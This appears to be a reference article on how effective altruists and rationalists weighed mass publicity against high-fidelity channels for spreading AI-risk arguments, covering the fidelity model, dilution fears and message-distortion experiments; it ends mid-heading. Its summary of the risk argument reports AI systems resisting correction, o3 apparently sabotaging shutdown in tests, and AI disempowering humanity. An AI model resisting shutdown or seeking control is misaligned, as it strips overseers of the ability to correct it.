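# High-fidelity transmission and the fear of diluted AI risk messages

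## The two fears and the communities that held them

High-fidelity transmission is the practice of spreading an idea through channels that keep most of its content, such as long texts, courses, conferences and private conversation. Fidelity is how closely the recipient's idea matches the sender's. AI risk here means the danger that highly capable AI escapes human control and causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that took up AI risk early, came to prefer high-fidelity channels to newspapers, television and social media. They expected mass publicity to garble the case for AI risk and to attract people who knew only the garbled version.

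For years the discussion was mostly among researchers, company executives and the policymakers they could reach directly, according to Transformer's April 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*. By then, some people who had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction were touring with a book and speaking at protests.

### The rationalists

The EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, describes the rationalist community as people interested in cognitive bias, Bayesian reasoning (using the rules of probability to revise beliefs given new evidence) and existential risk. They gather around the forum LessWrong, and their founding texts are the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI.

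Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about AI. The organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up AI development (Future of Life Institute, 2015). He concluded only later that making AI safe was the more important problem, and a very hard technical one.

LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's difficulty with teaching. Around 2001 Yudkowsky was running a mailing list and losing patience with correspondents who seemed unable to reason well about its topics. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky's attempts to teach Bayes' theorem failed, and Yudkowsky withdrew to work on AI safety directly. When that work went more slowly than hoped, Yudkowsky turned to teaching general reasoning skills to find and train people who could do the research. The resulting essays first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog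 that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson launched in November 2006, and became LessWrong's initial material in early 2009. Readers call them the Sequences because Yudkowsky arranged them in series with a set reading order.

From the start, newcomers read at length about how to judge arguments before they reached the argument about AI risk. *A brief history of LessWrong* reports that activity on the forum peaked between 2011 and 2013, then declined until a team under Oliver Habryka relaunched the site in 2017.

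### The effective altruists

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It had no settled name until October 2011 (a date recorded in the Longterm Wiki), when the philosopher William MacAskill, then a doctoral student at Oxford, asked colleagues for one. Its early members focused largely on malaria bednets and deworming, and some donated a kidney. By late 2025 the movement steered tens of billions of dollars in grants and counted AI among its top concerns, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

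The best-documented conversion is that of Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder close to the movement. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he first encountered the idea in 2007. His main objection then was that few people with relevant expertise seemed worried, and he guessed that they had good reasons but had not bothered to give them. After learning more about the machine learning field, he came to think that no discipline was responsible for the question. He went from sceptic to advocate and credited effective altruists with having seen the issue early. 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice organisation, has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

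Karnofsky also described the kind of argument that had come to seem worth serious attention as simple and logical, with surprising implications, and said that it "produces reflexive dissent and discomfort in many people". This helps explain the later caution about publicity. If people tend to reject a conclusion when they first hear it, a channel with room for little else will mostly put them off.

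Money and people tied the two communities together. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025, by Transformer's count. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) AI safety as a field is wider than either community, but all three share donors, conferences and friendships.

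### The argument in five claims

Full statements of the case for AI risk are long. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk*, broke it into six premises, each conditional on those before it: that powerful planning systems become feasible, that people have strong incentives to build them, that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, that some unsafe ones seek power, that this scales to the disempowerment of humanity, and that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe. MIRI's *The Problem*, from 2025, has five key points, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* has five claims of its own. The versions overlap enough to permit a shorter list, which is this reference's own yardstick for judging, in later sections, how much of the argument reached an audience:

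1. AI may come to exceed human abilities.
2. Developers cannot reliably give it the goals they intend.
3. A capable system with the wrong goals would resist correction.
4. The result could be human extinction.
5. Certain actions would lower the risk.

The argument for the opening claim is that there is no reason to think human ability is an upper limit. Computers don't have to fit inside skulls or run on slow neurons, as brains do. MIRI adds that in past cases AI passed the human level soon after reaching it.

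Developers train modern AI systems rather than write them line by line, and training can instil goals the developers didn't intend. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a system that learned to win a simple video game in which a coin always lay on the way to the finish. When researchers moved the coin off the shortest route, the system went after it and sometimes lost.

Resistance to correction separates the argument from ordinary worries about faulty technology. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and has more resources. An attempt to shut it down or retrain it is therefore an obstacle, and the system can treat it as one without fearing death. Carlsmith contrasted this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. 80,000 Hours cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged attempts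 to shut it down, and calls such findings suggestive.

On this view, humans go extinct because they compete with the AI system for resources and control, or stand in the way of what it builds. Estimates of the risk vary widely. Carlsmith put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, then raised it to above 10 per cent a year later. MIRI's research leadership would put the probability of extinction above 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response. A single figure also reveals little about the reasoning behind it. Six steps at 60 per cent each multiply to less than 5 per cent, but so do many other combinations, so two people may agree on the number while disagreeing on every step.

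As a remedy, MIRI wants a halt to progress towards superintelligence and the means to enforce it, while 80,000 Hours points to promising research and policy work. Carlsmith set remedies aside. The yardstick measures only whether an audience learned that something specific could help.

This short list omits the incentives that would lead a company to build and release a dangerous system, which Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours both treat as a separate step. A listener could therefore absorb all five claims and still wonder why anyone would do it. The list also covers only loss of control. In popular use, "doom" includes terrorists with AI-designed pathogens as well, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes, and the list doesn't measure what people have learned about that danger. Finally, it measures whether the argument reached people intact, not whether the argument is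 true, which philosophers still dispute. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the case for catastrophic risk, presents the power-seeking argument as holding under certain assumptions.

### Distorted messages and the wrong recruits

People preferred slow channels because of two fears, which they often voiced together. One was that the message would change on its way to the public. For example, a listener might come away believing that machines will wake up and hate us. That listener would remember the prediction of extinction but not the reasons for it, since the argument requires no malice, only a capable system with goals that leave humans out. This matters in practice because someone who expects hatred may be reassured by a friendly chatbot.

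The other fear was that publicity would bring in newcomers who understood the ideas poorly or wanted something else from them, and who would then speak in the community's name, vote on its forums and take its jobs.

Baron (2019), in *Movement collapse scenarios*, combined the two fears under the heading of dilution, one of four ways in which effective altruism might fail. In Baron's sequence, newcomers join in large numbers without understanding the core concepts, then misapply or politicise them, and discussion gets worse. The name "effective altruism" is then applied to so many things that it loses its meaning, and the original ideas become impossible to communicate. Baron doubted that the founders could start again under another name, because outsiders would still interpret them through the diluted version. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a coordinating body for the movement, had already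 used the danger of dilution as an argument against mass media in a 2017 essay.

Baron thought dilution was worse for some causes than for others. Where the aim is to reduce poverty or animal suffering, a slight improvement in how large parts of society make decisions might outweigh any damage to the movement. Baron thought this very unlikely for existential risk, where success may depend on the quality of the ideas of a relatively small number of people. Much of the case for caution about AI depends on that premise. The premise looks stronger if the bottleneck is technical research and weaker if it is legislation, which needs voters' support. Despite this concern about dilution, Baron closed by warning against ideological isolation.

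Either fear can come true without the other, since an accurate message may still attract opportunists and a garbled one may attract nobody. The remedies also differ, because a better choice of channel protects the message, while a community worried about recruits has to control how fast it grows and how it trains people. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, combined the two fears in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He wrote that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024, often through sensationalist social media accounts, and that their language and extreme demands made a backlash inevitable. Some of those demands would have stopped his company, which is a reason to want better evidence for the claim than his impression.

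### Other reasons for avoiding publicity

People with either fear could still want a large audience. Yudkowsky wrote a very long and very popular Harry Potter fan fiction to teach rationality, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which is hundreds of pages long, was a bestseller.

People in the field also had reasons for silence unrelated to garbling. The most important was the worry that attention would start a race. Transformer notes that *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. If so, the message did harm even though it was transmitted accurately, because readers understood that AI might become enormously powerful and decided to build it. High-fidelity transmission doesn't prevent that and may make it worse.

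Others doubted that talk of extinction would move anyone. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues this from psychology and opinion research, and finds little strong evidence that years of prominent warnings had raised public interest in regulating AI. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* warns of polarisation, citing the precedent of climate change, where half of the American public grew more sceptical as scientific opinion converged. Some also thought private meetings with officials were a better use of time than interviews.

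These motives are hard to tell apart from outside because they all lead to silence. So a researcher's refusal to appear on television in 2015 is, by itself, poor evidence that they feared dilution.

### Five testable claims

The two fears, and the preference built on them, come down to five claims that evidence could support or undermine:

1. Mass channels distort the argument.
2. The distortion does lasting harm.
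3. Publicity brings in weaker entrants.
4. Growth erodes a community's standards and aims.
5. Slow, deep transmission does better once one counts its costs.

Even if mass channels distort the message, the harm may not last, because a crude first impression might fade or might send people to the longer texts. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, came to the subject through an article that Yudkowsky wrote for *TIME* in 2023, and went on to run a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, hired Sherman as director of public engagement. It parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks later, after recordings surfaced of a podcast in which Sherman called burning down the labs the "proper reaction" to what the companies were doing. Sherman expressed regret for the wording and said the intended point was that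 the public would want AI shut down. Transformer, which reports the case, treats Sherman as worth hearing, though someone who fears dilution could cite the same career as a textbook example of it. Settling whether publicity lowers the quality of entrants would require comparing the people it brings in with those who came by the slow route, rather than relying on single cases.

A group's aims and its standards of reasoning can erode independently, so each kind of erosion needs separate evidence. Members of a forum may drift to other causes while still arguing rigorously, and a campaign's reasoning may get sloppy even though its goal hasn't changed. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries chiefly about aims, because he thinks a popular movement that tries to address everyone's concerns about AI may drop extinction from its demands.

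The comparison between slow and fast transmission is the hardest to test because there is no obvious common measure for a course that teaches a thousand people a full standard for judging AI risk and a post that gives a hundred million people one claim. If a few researchers will decide the outcome, the course is clearly more useful, but if legislatures will, it may not be. The drawbacks of slow transmission also include the people it never reached and the chance it gave industry lobbyists and populist politicians to define the subject first.

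### From LessWrong to the autumn of 2026

Later sections test the claims against the events below. The dates for the warnings from inside AI companies follow Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

- Early 2009: Yudkowsky founds LessWrong.
- October 2011: MacAskill's search for a name begins; "effective altruism" is the result.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
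- 2016: Karnofsky announces a change of mind on AI risk.
- 2017: The Centre for Effective Altruism publishes its essay on fidelity.
- August 2019: Baron describes the dilution scenario.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2023: Yudkowsky writes in *TIME*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, and hundreds of scientists and public figures sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. A wave of newcomers reaches LessWrong.
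- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic.
- March 2026: Protesters march in San Francisco under the name Stop the AI Race.
- July 2026: More than 1,100 employees of AI companies sign an open letter on pacing AI development.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, resigning from Anthropic, posts a warning on X that passes 150 million views within two days, by the count of Forlini (2026).

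## The fidelity model: how the choice of channel changes an idea

In May 2017, Vaughan (2017) offered a theory to support the preference for slow channels in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, an essay written for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Vaughan argued that people building the effective altruism movement should choose channels that keep the nuance of its ideas, and should therefore be sceptical of the mass media. The essay is short and doesn't discuss AI risk, but effective altruists went on citing it in arguments about publicity of any kind.

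Vaughan began with the telephone game, in which players whisper a message along a line and the last one announces something quite different. Each player must understand the message, remember it and repeat it, and errors accumulate. If the players pass a written note instead, little changes except where someone's handwriting is bad, and if they forward an email, the last player gets an exact copy. Channels therefore range from those that preserve almost nothing of a message to those that preserve almost all of it.

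Vaughan acknowledged that the game is only a loose analogy for the actual worry. Newspaper readers receive the words intact, but effective altruism consists of many connected ideas and a short article has no room for most of them, so readers come away with something similar to the original but different. One example was the belief that effective altruists care only about interventions backed by randomised trials. Copying the words more accurately doesn't help, because a slogan repeated exactly still leaves out most of the ideas. Vaughan thought cleverer framing might help but probably couldn't solve the problem alone.

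### Four components

Vaughan compared channels on four components. Breadth is how many ideas a speaker can explore, and depth is how much nuance the speaker can add to them. Environment is whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds. Feedback is whether the speaker can adapt the message over time to make it more accurate. Vaughan's own examples were a heated political argument on Twitter, which fails on all four, and a long personal conversation, which does well. The rows for a newspaper interview and a book are based on the same four components.

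| Channel | Breadth | Depth | Environment | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated argument on Twitter | Low: a post holds one idea at most | Low: no room for qualifications | Poor: people are defending a side | Poor: many replies, few of them useful |
| Newspaper interview | Low: the journalist picks one or two ideas | Low to fair: a caveat may reach the text but seldom the headline | Fair: readers are calm but often skimming | Poor: the speaker can't revise a printed quotation |
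| Book | High | High | Fair: readers have time but read alone | Slow: the author can respond only in a later edition |
| Long conversation | High | High | Good: people seem to update better face to face | Immediate: the speaker can ask what the listener understood |

Of the four factors, only environment concerns persuasion rather than accuracy. A hostile reader may understand an argument perfectly and still reject it. Persuasion and accuracy overlap, since irritated people also misread, but a channel can score well on environment simply because it tends to produce agreement. Anyone who uses the model has to be careful not to count every rejection as a misunderstanding.

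### Earning to give

Vaughan's main example was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. MacAskill had defended it in a 15-page paper in a philosophy journal, and a colleague had written a 100-page master's thesis on it. The full argument involves replaceability (what would happen if someone else took the job), comparative advantage, and career capital (the skills and connections that make a person more useful later). The press then covered the idea under headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

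The simplification started before any journalist was involved. In late 2011, at the height of the Occupy protests, MacAskill gave a talk at Oxford titled "Want an ethical career? Become a banker." In February 2013, *To save the world, don't get a job at a charity* (MacAskill, 2013), a popular article whose full headline went on to recommend Wall Street, made the argument in three steps. First, a career in finance typically pays over $10 million in total, compared with about $2.5 million in the charity sector, so someone who donates half could fund two charity workers and still live on double what a charity job would have paid. Second, someone who takes a charity job usually displaces a candidate who would have done it nearly as well, whereas the runner-up for a bank job would probably have given little away. Third, a donor can pick the best charities and switch between them freely, and charities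 differ greatly in what they achieve per dollar. A guide dog costs about $40,000, while curing one person of trachoma, an eye disease that can blind, costs less than $25.

That version omits career capital and any statement that the path suits only some people. A radio item, The Takeaway's *Want to Give Back?* (2013), faithfully repeated the three parts of its argument the same day, but the text it drew on was already simplified.

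Three months later The Washington Post ran Dylan Matthews's "Join Wall Street" article, which profiled Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old computer science graduate who worked for a high-frequency trading firm and gave his money to the Against Malaria Foundation. Matthews included the caveat and was more careful on this point than MacAskill had been in his own article. He wrote that neither MacAskill nor the organisations involved thought earning to give was "necessarily the best choice for all or even most people", and he listed policy work, advocacy and research as alternatives.

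It made little difference to what people took away. Responding to the commentary that followed in *The New York Times*, *National Review* and elsewhere, 80,000 Hours said that one of the most widespread misunderstandings was that it considered earning to give the best path for the typical person. Some critics had understood the idea and disagreed with it. David Brooks argued in *The New York Times* that people come to resemble their daily work and that a hedge fund would weaken a donor's commitment. 80,000 Hours agreed that this was a worry but thought the risk manageable. Despite the confusion, the article, helped by a TED talk by the philosopher Peter Singer, brought more than 10,000 visitors to the organisation's website in two weeks.

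The caveat was lost at several points, only some of them in the media. The next episode is harder to explain with the model. *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public list of its errors, describes a conference in San Francisco in August 2014 where many attendees, "supposedly the people who know us best", saw 80,000 Hours mainly as the group that promotes earning to give. These people had access to the long articles and conversations. 80,000 Hours attributed the problem partly to the press and partly to earning to give being its most memorable idea, and said it could have done much more to correct the impression.

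When 80,000 Hours did correct the impression, it overcorrected. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, a post by someone about to join the staff, describes readers who concluded that earning to give was a bad option for almost everyone, or that the movement no longer needed money. The staff had kept repeating that effective altruism was "not all about earning to give" for people who read about the subject once a year, but regular readers, many of whom had never believed it was, heard the message again and again. An audience's existing beliefs evidently matter a great deal, and none of the model's four components covers them.

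A similar thing happened with AI. In early 2020 a member of 80,000 Hours' staff informally polled several highly engaged effective altruists, who thought the organisation valued careers in AI two to five times more highly, relative to other work on the long-term future, than its staff did. The poll was tiny, but its respondents followed these ideas far more closely than casual newspaper readers do. They had probably understood the individual arguments well enough but got the emphasis wrong, because they judged it by which topics came up most often. 80,000 Hours decided against a blunt corrective post because its earlier one on earning to give had "created a much stronger meme than we intended".

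### Dilution and the change of strategy

Vaughan connected fidelity to two other ideas circulating at CEA. One was a model of growth that separates how much people know about a movement from how much they like it, so a crude headline may make a movement better known without making people like it more. The other was the "dilution model of movement collapse". When effective altruists call a cause high-impact, they mean that strong arguments or evidence support it, that the problem is large and relatively neglected, and that someone could solve it. Vaughan suggested that the phrase might over time come to mean only that a cause has some evidence behind it and some plausible things to do, so that following the movement's ideas would hardly change what anyone did.

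This is narrower than the scenario Baron described two years later, because existing members could let the standard slip by themselves, without a crowd of newcomers. Vaughan was also more tentative about it than its name suggests, being "uncertain about whether this is a serious worry" and claiming only that, if it is, low-fidelity messages would make it much worse. The essay gives no example of a movement that collapsed this way.

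The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) still shifted its work away from the mass media, which had been a key focus, and towards books and podcasts. It put more effort into bringing people together in person, through local groups, its EA Global conferences and the smaller EAGx conferences, reasoning that a conversation can directly address whatever the other person has misunderstood. It also became more interested in academic credibility, since universities are a high-fidelity channel and can open up others. CEA's *Models of Community Building* puts the advice more mildly than many people remember, and asks readers to think about how to keep nuance "when using any platform".

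### Reach against fidelity

The model has no rule for combining its four components, and two defensible rules can rank the same channels differently. Suppose that, on a scale of 1 to 3, a book scores 3 for breadth, 3 for depth, 2 for environment and 1 for feedback, while a question-and-answer session scores 2 for everything. The book ranks higher if the scores are added, by 9 to 8, but the session ranks higher if each channel is judged by its lowest score, by 2 to 1.

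A bigger gap is that the model has no measure of how much reach is worth. Vaughan granted that the articles on earning to give had probably reached many orders of magnitude more people than the philosophy paper, and that "in some cases this is fine", but gave no way to tell which cases. An example with invented numbers shows how much this gap matters. A course teaches 1,000 people, each of whom keeps 80 per cent of an argument, and a post reaches 1 million people, each of whom keeps 5 per cent. The table counts one full understanding as one unit of value.

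| How value depends on the share a person keeps | Course | Post |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share | 800 | 50,000 |
| In proportion to its square | 640 | 2,500 |
| In proportion to its cube | 512 | 125 |
| In proportion, but zero for anyone who keeps less than half | 800 | 0 |

In general, if N people each keep a share f of the argument and the total value is N × f^k, the course produces more value once k is above about 2.5. When k is high, fragments of the argument are nearly worthless and most of the value comes from the last pieces. That is plausible for technical researchers but much less so for voters, who may need only one or two of the claims. Disagreements about publicity for AI risk are often about k, though people seldom describe them that way.

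In the example so far, a fragment is useless at worst. Suppose instead that each reader of the post also does a twentieth as much harm as a full understanding does good, by spreading a false version or by refusing to listen later. Because the post has a million readers, even this small harm per person cancels all 50,000 of its units in the first row of the table.

Vaughan later came to accept this point in a comment on plans to publicise effective giving, the narrower idea that donors should look for charities that achieve the most. Vaughan wrote that the essay had left out risk assessment and that some misunderstandings are more harmful than others. Effective giving seemed fairly safe to spread because it is close to ideas people already hold and because earlier attempts had caused no particular trouble. Vaughan asked for counterexamples, and the one a reader offered had arisen in a conversation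 between two people, not in the media, and had probably affected only one person's donations.

AI risk does worse than charity on both criteria, given the films about malevolent robots and the part Bostrom's book may have played in the founding of OpenAI. So there is a case for communicating about AI risk more carefully. But that case depends on which misunderstandings are likely, and a general preference for long formats is a crude way to guard against them.

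### Critics of the media policy

Five years after the essay, Arepo (2022), a contributor to the movement's forum, complained in *Revisiting EA's media policy* that CEA had built a policy on anecdotes and never checked the results. Arepo used animal advocacy as a counterexample. The animal rights movement altered Singer's original argument for animal welfare, and people who merely eat less meat practise a diluted form of the veganism he advocated. Both are distortions by Vaughan's standard, but Arepo judged them strongly good for animals. Eating half as much meat does roughly half the good of giving it up, so k is close to 1 here. The example doesn't show whether half an argument about AI has anywhere near half the value of the whole.

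Nobody in the discussion had better data. One commenter suggested, half-jokingly, that effective altruists toss a coin to decide each interview request and compare the resulting articles. *Effective outreach* (rsturrock, 2021) had already proposed a more practical experiment, in which people would be shown strong, weak or unrelated arguments at random and then measured on how receptive they were to the movement's principles. That would test whether hearing a poor version of an idea first makes people less receptive to a better one, as the case for caution largely assumes.

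Arepo also doubted that effective altruism is very nuanced at its core. Its public critics rarely seemed to have the facts wrong. They reacted to it differently, or they objected to how people put it into practice, as Brooks had. A popular essay in the movement also argues that effective altruism is a question, not an ideology. If so, a version that departs from the current one need not be worse, since the public might improve on the answers. People can still distort the question, for example by thinking that effective altruism asks how to get rich, but the objection does count against guarding particular answers. It has less force for AI risk, which is a set of claims about what will happen, so a garbled version is more likely to be wrong.

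The most debated complaint was that if an organisation persuades its supporters to avoid journalists, its detractors will supply a larger share of the quotations. One of Arepo's three anecdotes concerned a hotel in Blackpool that housed effective altruists for free. The residents turned away a reporter from *The Economist*, who wrote the story anyway and ended it with a neighbour grumbling about the noise. The story is weak evidence against CEA, because the woman who had turned the reporter away replied that she was exhausted, worried about attracting freeloaders and wary from her own experience of the press. Arepo then amended the post. Another example of others filling the silence is a TikTok video mentioned in *Charlie G's quick takes*, which had almost 1 million views by the platform's count. The video treated Singer's moral argument seriously and then turned unfriendly, partly over the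 money spent on AI safety conferences.

People with experience of journalists disagreed sharply in the replies to Arepo. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that almost everyone he knew who had given interviews about the community regretted it, because reporters had twisted their words. Sebastian Schwiecker, who founded a German organisation for effective giving, had spoken to 20 or 30 journalists in three years and found every experience positive. Both accounts may well be right. Schwiecker said his situation was special because he mostly discussed giving to charity, and because reporters' questions were probably more basic in Germany and Switzerland, where far fewer people know of the movement.

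Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, defended caution by citing surveys in which only about 5 per cent of members had come in through the media, although most people had heard of effective altruism that way. A small media presence might therefore keep 95 per cent of the recruits and, he guessed, make only a fifth as many enemies. Arepo answered that people are bad at reporting what influenced them, as advertisers know. Someone who joins after talking to a friend may have been willing to listen because of an article they read two years earlier.

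Todd also thought Arepo overstated how strict and how powerful CEA was. By his account, CEA limited media coverage only from about 2017 to 2019 and became much more open to it from 2020. In guidance on the EA Forum, CEA offered people advice on whether and how to respond to reporters, and mentioned that it had no full-time media staff. But it was slow to contradict errors in public. *EA will likely get more attention soon*, a 2022 post, explains that advisers had told organisations never to repeat a misconception, even to deny it, and to describe what they did believe instead.

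### Is social media always low-fidelity?

Some people accept the model but reject the conclusion that effective altruists should stay off social media. One campaigner, who had advised politicians and trained some 500 activists, agreed that Twitter is a poor place for nuance but argued that people there will form an impression of a movement whether or not it takes part. If it doesn't, they will meet an "almost you" put together from what others have said. Through an official account, the movement can at least state its position in its own words and point readers to something longer. On this view, its tweets should be compared with the short messages others would post about it, rather than with books.

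In 2026 a former growth specialist from the technology industry argued the opposite. Platforms do well when users feel something at once and can share it with little effort, whereas reasoning about probabilities or global risks requires people to slow down. An idea therefore goes viral only after someone compresses it into a provocation, and the algorithm promotes the most extreme version. According to the specialist, the most widely spread versions of arguments about AI timelines were often unrecognisable to the researchers who worked on them, and those researchers then spent hours in threads correcting bad-faith readings.

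If this is right, the picture of a continuum needs changing. A narrow channel loses detail from any message, and a skilled writer can choose which detail, but a ranking algorithm picks among thousands of competing versions, and one careful version has little effect on which of them wins. The official account would still help people who look for it but would do little to change what everyone else sees. However, the argument rests on one person's observation of social media feeds, and its author was unsure how much nuance is worth losing for the sake of outreach.

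The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has moved away from its old policy, more because of scandal than theory. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known person earning to give, and 80,000 Hours had featured him as a positive example. Much of the public then came to know effective altruism through his case. In *Stewardship*, a CEA strategy from March 2025, the chief executive conceded that the community, including CEA, had under-invested in external communications and "let critics define us". He promised to address a wider audience.

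Progress has been slow. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), the communications team began 2025 with one full-time member, aimed for seven and finished with three. Its social media following grew by 15 per cent, and for 2026 it was considering pitches to the media, more podcasts and content with wider reach. Public opinion of the movement seemed to have stabilised, but CEA thought its own efforts probably had not made a measurable difference.

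## How much of a message survives retelling

Vaughan ranked channels without estimating how much of an idea each one loses. Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, gave some estimates in a short essay, *You Get About Five Words*, which people in both communities were still linking to in 2026. Arnold asked how much nuance a group can share if its members want to act together.

Someone who talks to one colleague for three hours every working day, at 100 words a minute, speaks about 4.3 million words in a year and can clear up confusion as it arises. Ten people might all agree to read a few books. A hundred people might read just as much, but they won't all read the same books, so all they have in common is several blog posts.

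| People to coordinate | What they can all share | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A year of daily conversation | 4.3 million |
| 10 | A few books | 200,000 |
| 100 | Several blog posts, or a book's worth if they like reading | Up to 50,000 |
| 1,000 | One blog post | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Thousands | A slogan | About 5 |

Arnold warned at the start of the essay that "all numbers are made up and/or sketchily sourced", and later expressed more confidence in the word counts than in the audience sizes. The last row doesn't fit the pattern of the first four, where the number of people multiplied by the number of words stays between about 1 million and 5 million. If that pattern continued, 10,000 people could share a few hundred words, which is enough to state all five claims about AI risk. Arnold's only support for the drop to five words was having watched communication succeed and fail at different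 scales.

The figures also describe what everyone in a group can be expected to know, which is much less than a typical member knows. How much that matters depends on the task. One commenter noted that some problems require everyone to make the same choice, while in others each extra participant adds something. When each participant adds something, it may be better for people to understand the subject well, each in their own way, than to agree on a slogan.

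### Responsibility for the short version

Arnold wrote the essay after a dispute over the phrase "EA is talent constrained". Effective altruists who used it meant that organisations needed particular rare skills more than money. Many readers took it to mean that any reasonably talented person could get a job at these organisations, and some were angry when they couldn't. The 80,000 Hours article behind the phrase had been fairly nuanced.

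Arnold concluded that communicators should choose ideas that "degrade gracefully", meaning that they remain useful after losing their nuance, and that the community should hold its leading thinkers to this standard. A reader of the essay gave an example from the pandemic: "Outside, social distance, wear mask." This leaves out the reasoning, but people who follow it are still safer.

Another commenter objected that this asks too much of intellectuals, who already have the hard job of getting a theory right and explaining it to anyone willing to learn. The commenter did, however, hold the leader of a mass movement accountable for "the monster spawned by the five-word summary of your manifesto", and thought effective altruists and rationalists were in trouble because they wanted to be both a mass movement and a serious intellectual community. Arnold agreed that the duty falls mainly on mass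 movements, and estimated that LessWrong had only 100 to 200 serious contributors.

The division of labour is sensible but hard to maintain, because researchers who write only for colleagues can't stop journalists or activists from summarising their work. It also helps to know which parts of a message usually disappear in retelling, and there is experimental evidence on this.

### What people pass on

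A transmission-chain experiment is a controlled version of the telephone game, in which nobody after the first person sees the original. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) distinguishes two ways a message can change along such a chain. People make mistakes, which those after them inherit, and they summarise, keeping what seems essential and dropping the rest.

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett made the method, which he called serial reproduction, famous in *Remembering* (1932). According to Dallinger's *Bartlett (1932), stories*, a guide to rerunning the experiment, the material took on features of the participants' own culture as they passed it along. Bartlett's results were informal observations and give no reliable rate of loss.

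*Bartlett revisited* (2014) reports a controlled comparison of one person recalling a word list several times with a list being passed from person to person. Participants learned lists of related words that tend to make people falsely remember another word on the same theme. The number of correct words held steady when the same person repeated the recall, but fell markedly when the list passed between people. The number of false words hardly changed as the list was passed on, so they made up a growing share of what people recalled, apparently because they fitted the theme so well.

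Familiar material survives retelling better. In a later experiment with chains of five reproductions, people recalled a well-known urban myth about a vanishing hitchhiker more accurately than "The War of the Ghosts", the unfamiliar folk tale that Bartlett had used. Their recall was also more accurate when they expected a strict audience. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points out that Bartlett recorded some impressively accurate recall, and argues that the experiments don't show memory to be inherently unreliable. If familiarity protects a story, the prospects for AI risk messages are poor, because most people know a story about robots that turn on their makers but few know one about training that instils the wrong goals.

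### When the message is about a danger

Moussaid, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, used chains of ten people to study how news of a danger spreads. The first person in each chain read media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, and then told the next person about it. The messages became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different from one chain to another. People passed on their sense of how dangerous triclosan was more reliably than the facts, because they adjusted the message to fit what they already believed.

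The researchers described the effect of a message on its recipient with a simple formula:

new concern = old concern + α × (s − old concern)

Concern runs from 0 to 1. The signal is the share of a message's positive and negative statements that are negative. Moussaid and colleagues estimated α, which measures how far the message moves the recipient, at 0.45. So someone who starts with a concern of 0.26 and reads articles with a signal of 0.81 ends up at about 0.5, roughly halfway between the old opinion and the message.

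That person then writes a message of their own, and its slant depends partly on how worried they were to begin with. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, found a correlation of 0.29 between initial worry and slant among 141 people who did the triclosan task. The link is modest, but it operates at every step in a chain. In the 2015 team's computer simulations, small biases became more extreme as messages spread, even when the original message contradicted them. Retelling may therefore make a worried group more worried, but it may also make a group that finds the subject silly more dismissive.

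Some dangers seem especially prone to exaggeration. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) used 14 chains with 154 people, with half of the chains on nuclear energy and half on food additives. The starting articles had as many positive statements as negative ones. Over the whole experiment, 74 per cent of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65 per cent for food additives, and only the nuclear messages became measurably more negative along the chain. Jagiello and Hills chose nuclear energy as a "dread risk", one that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. Human extinction from AI fits that description at least as well, though nobody in these experiments wrote about it. People who knew more about the subject beforehand passed on fewer negative statements.

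If messages about AI risk change in retelling the way messages about nuclear energy do, the last person in a chain of retellings is likely to fear extinction without knowing the reasons for that fear.

### Most of the loss comes at the first step

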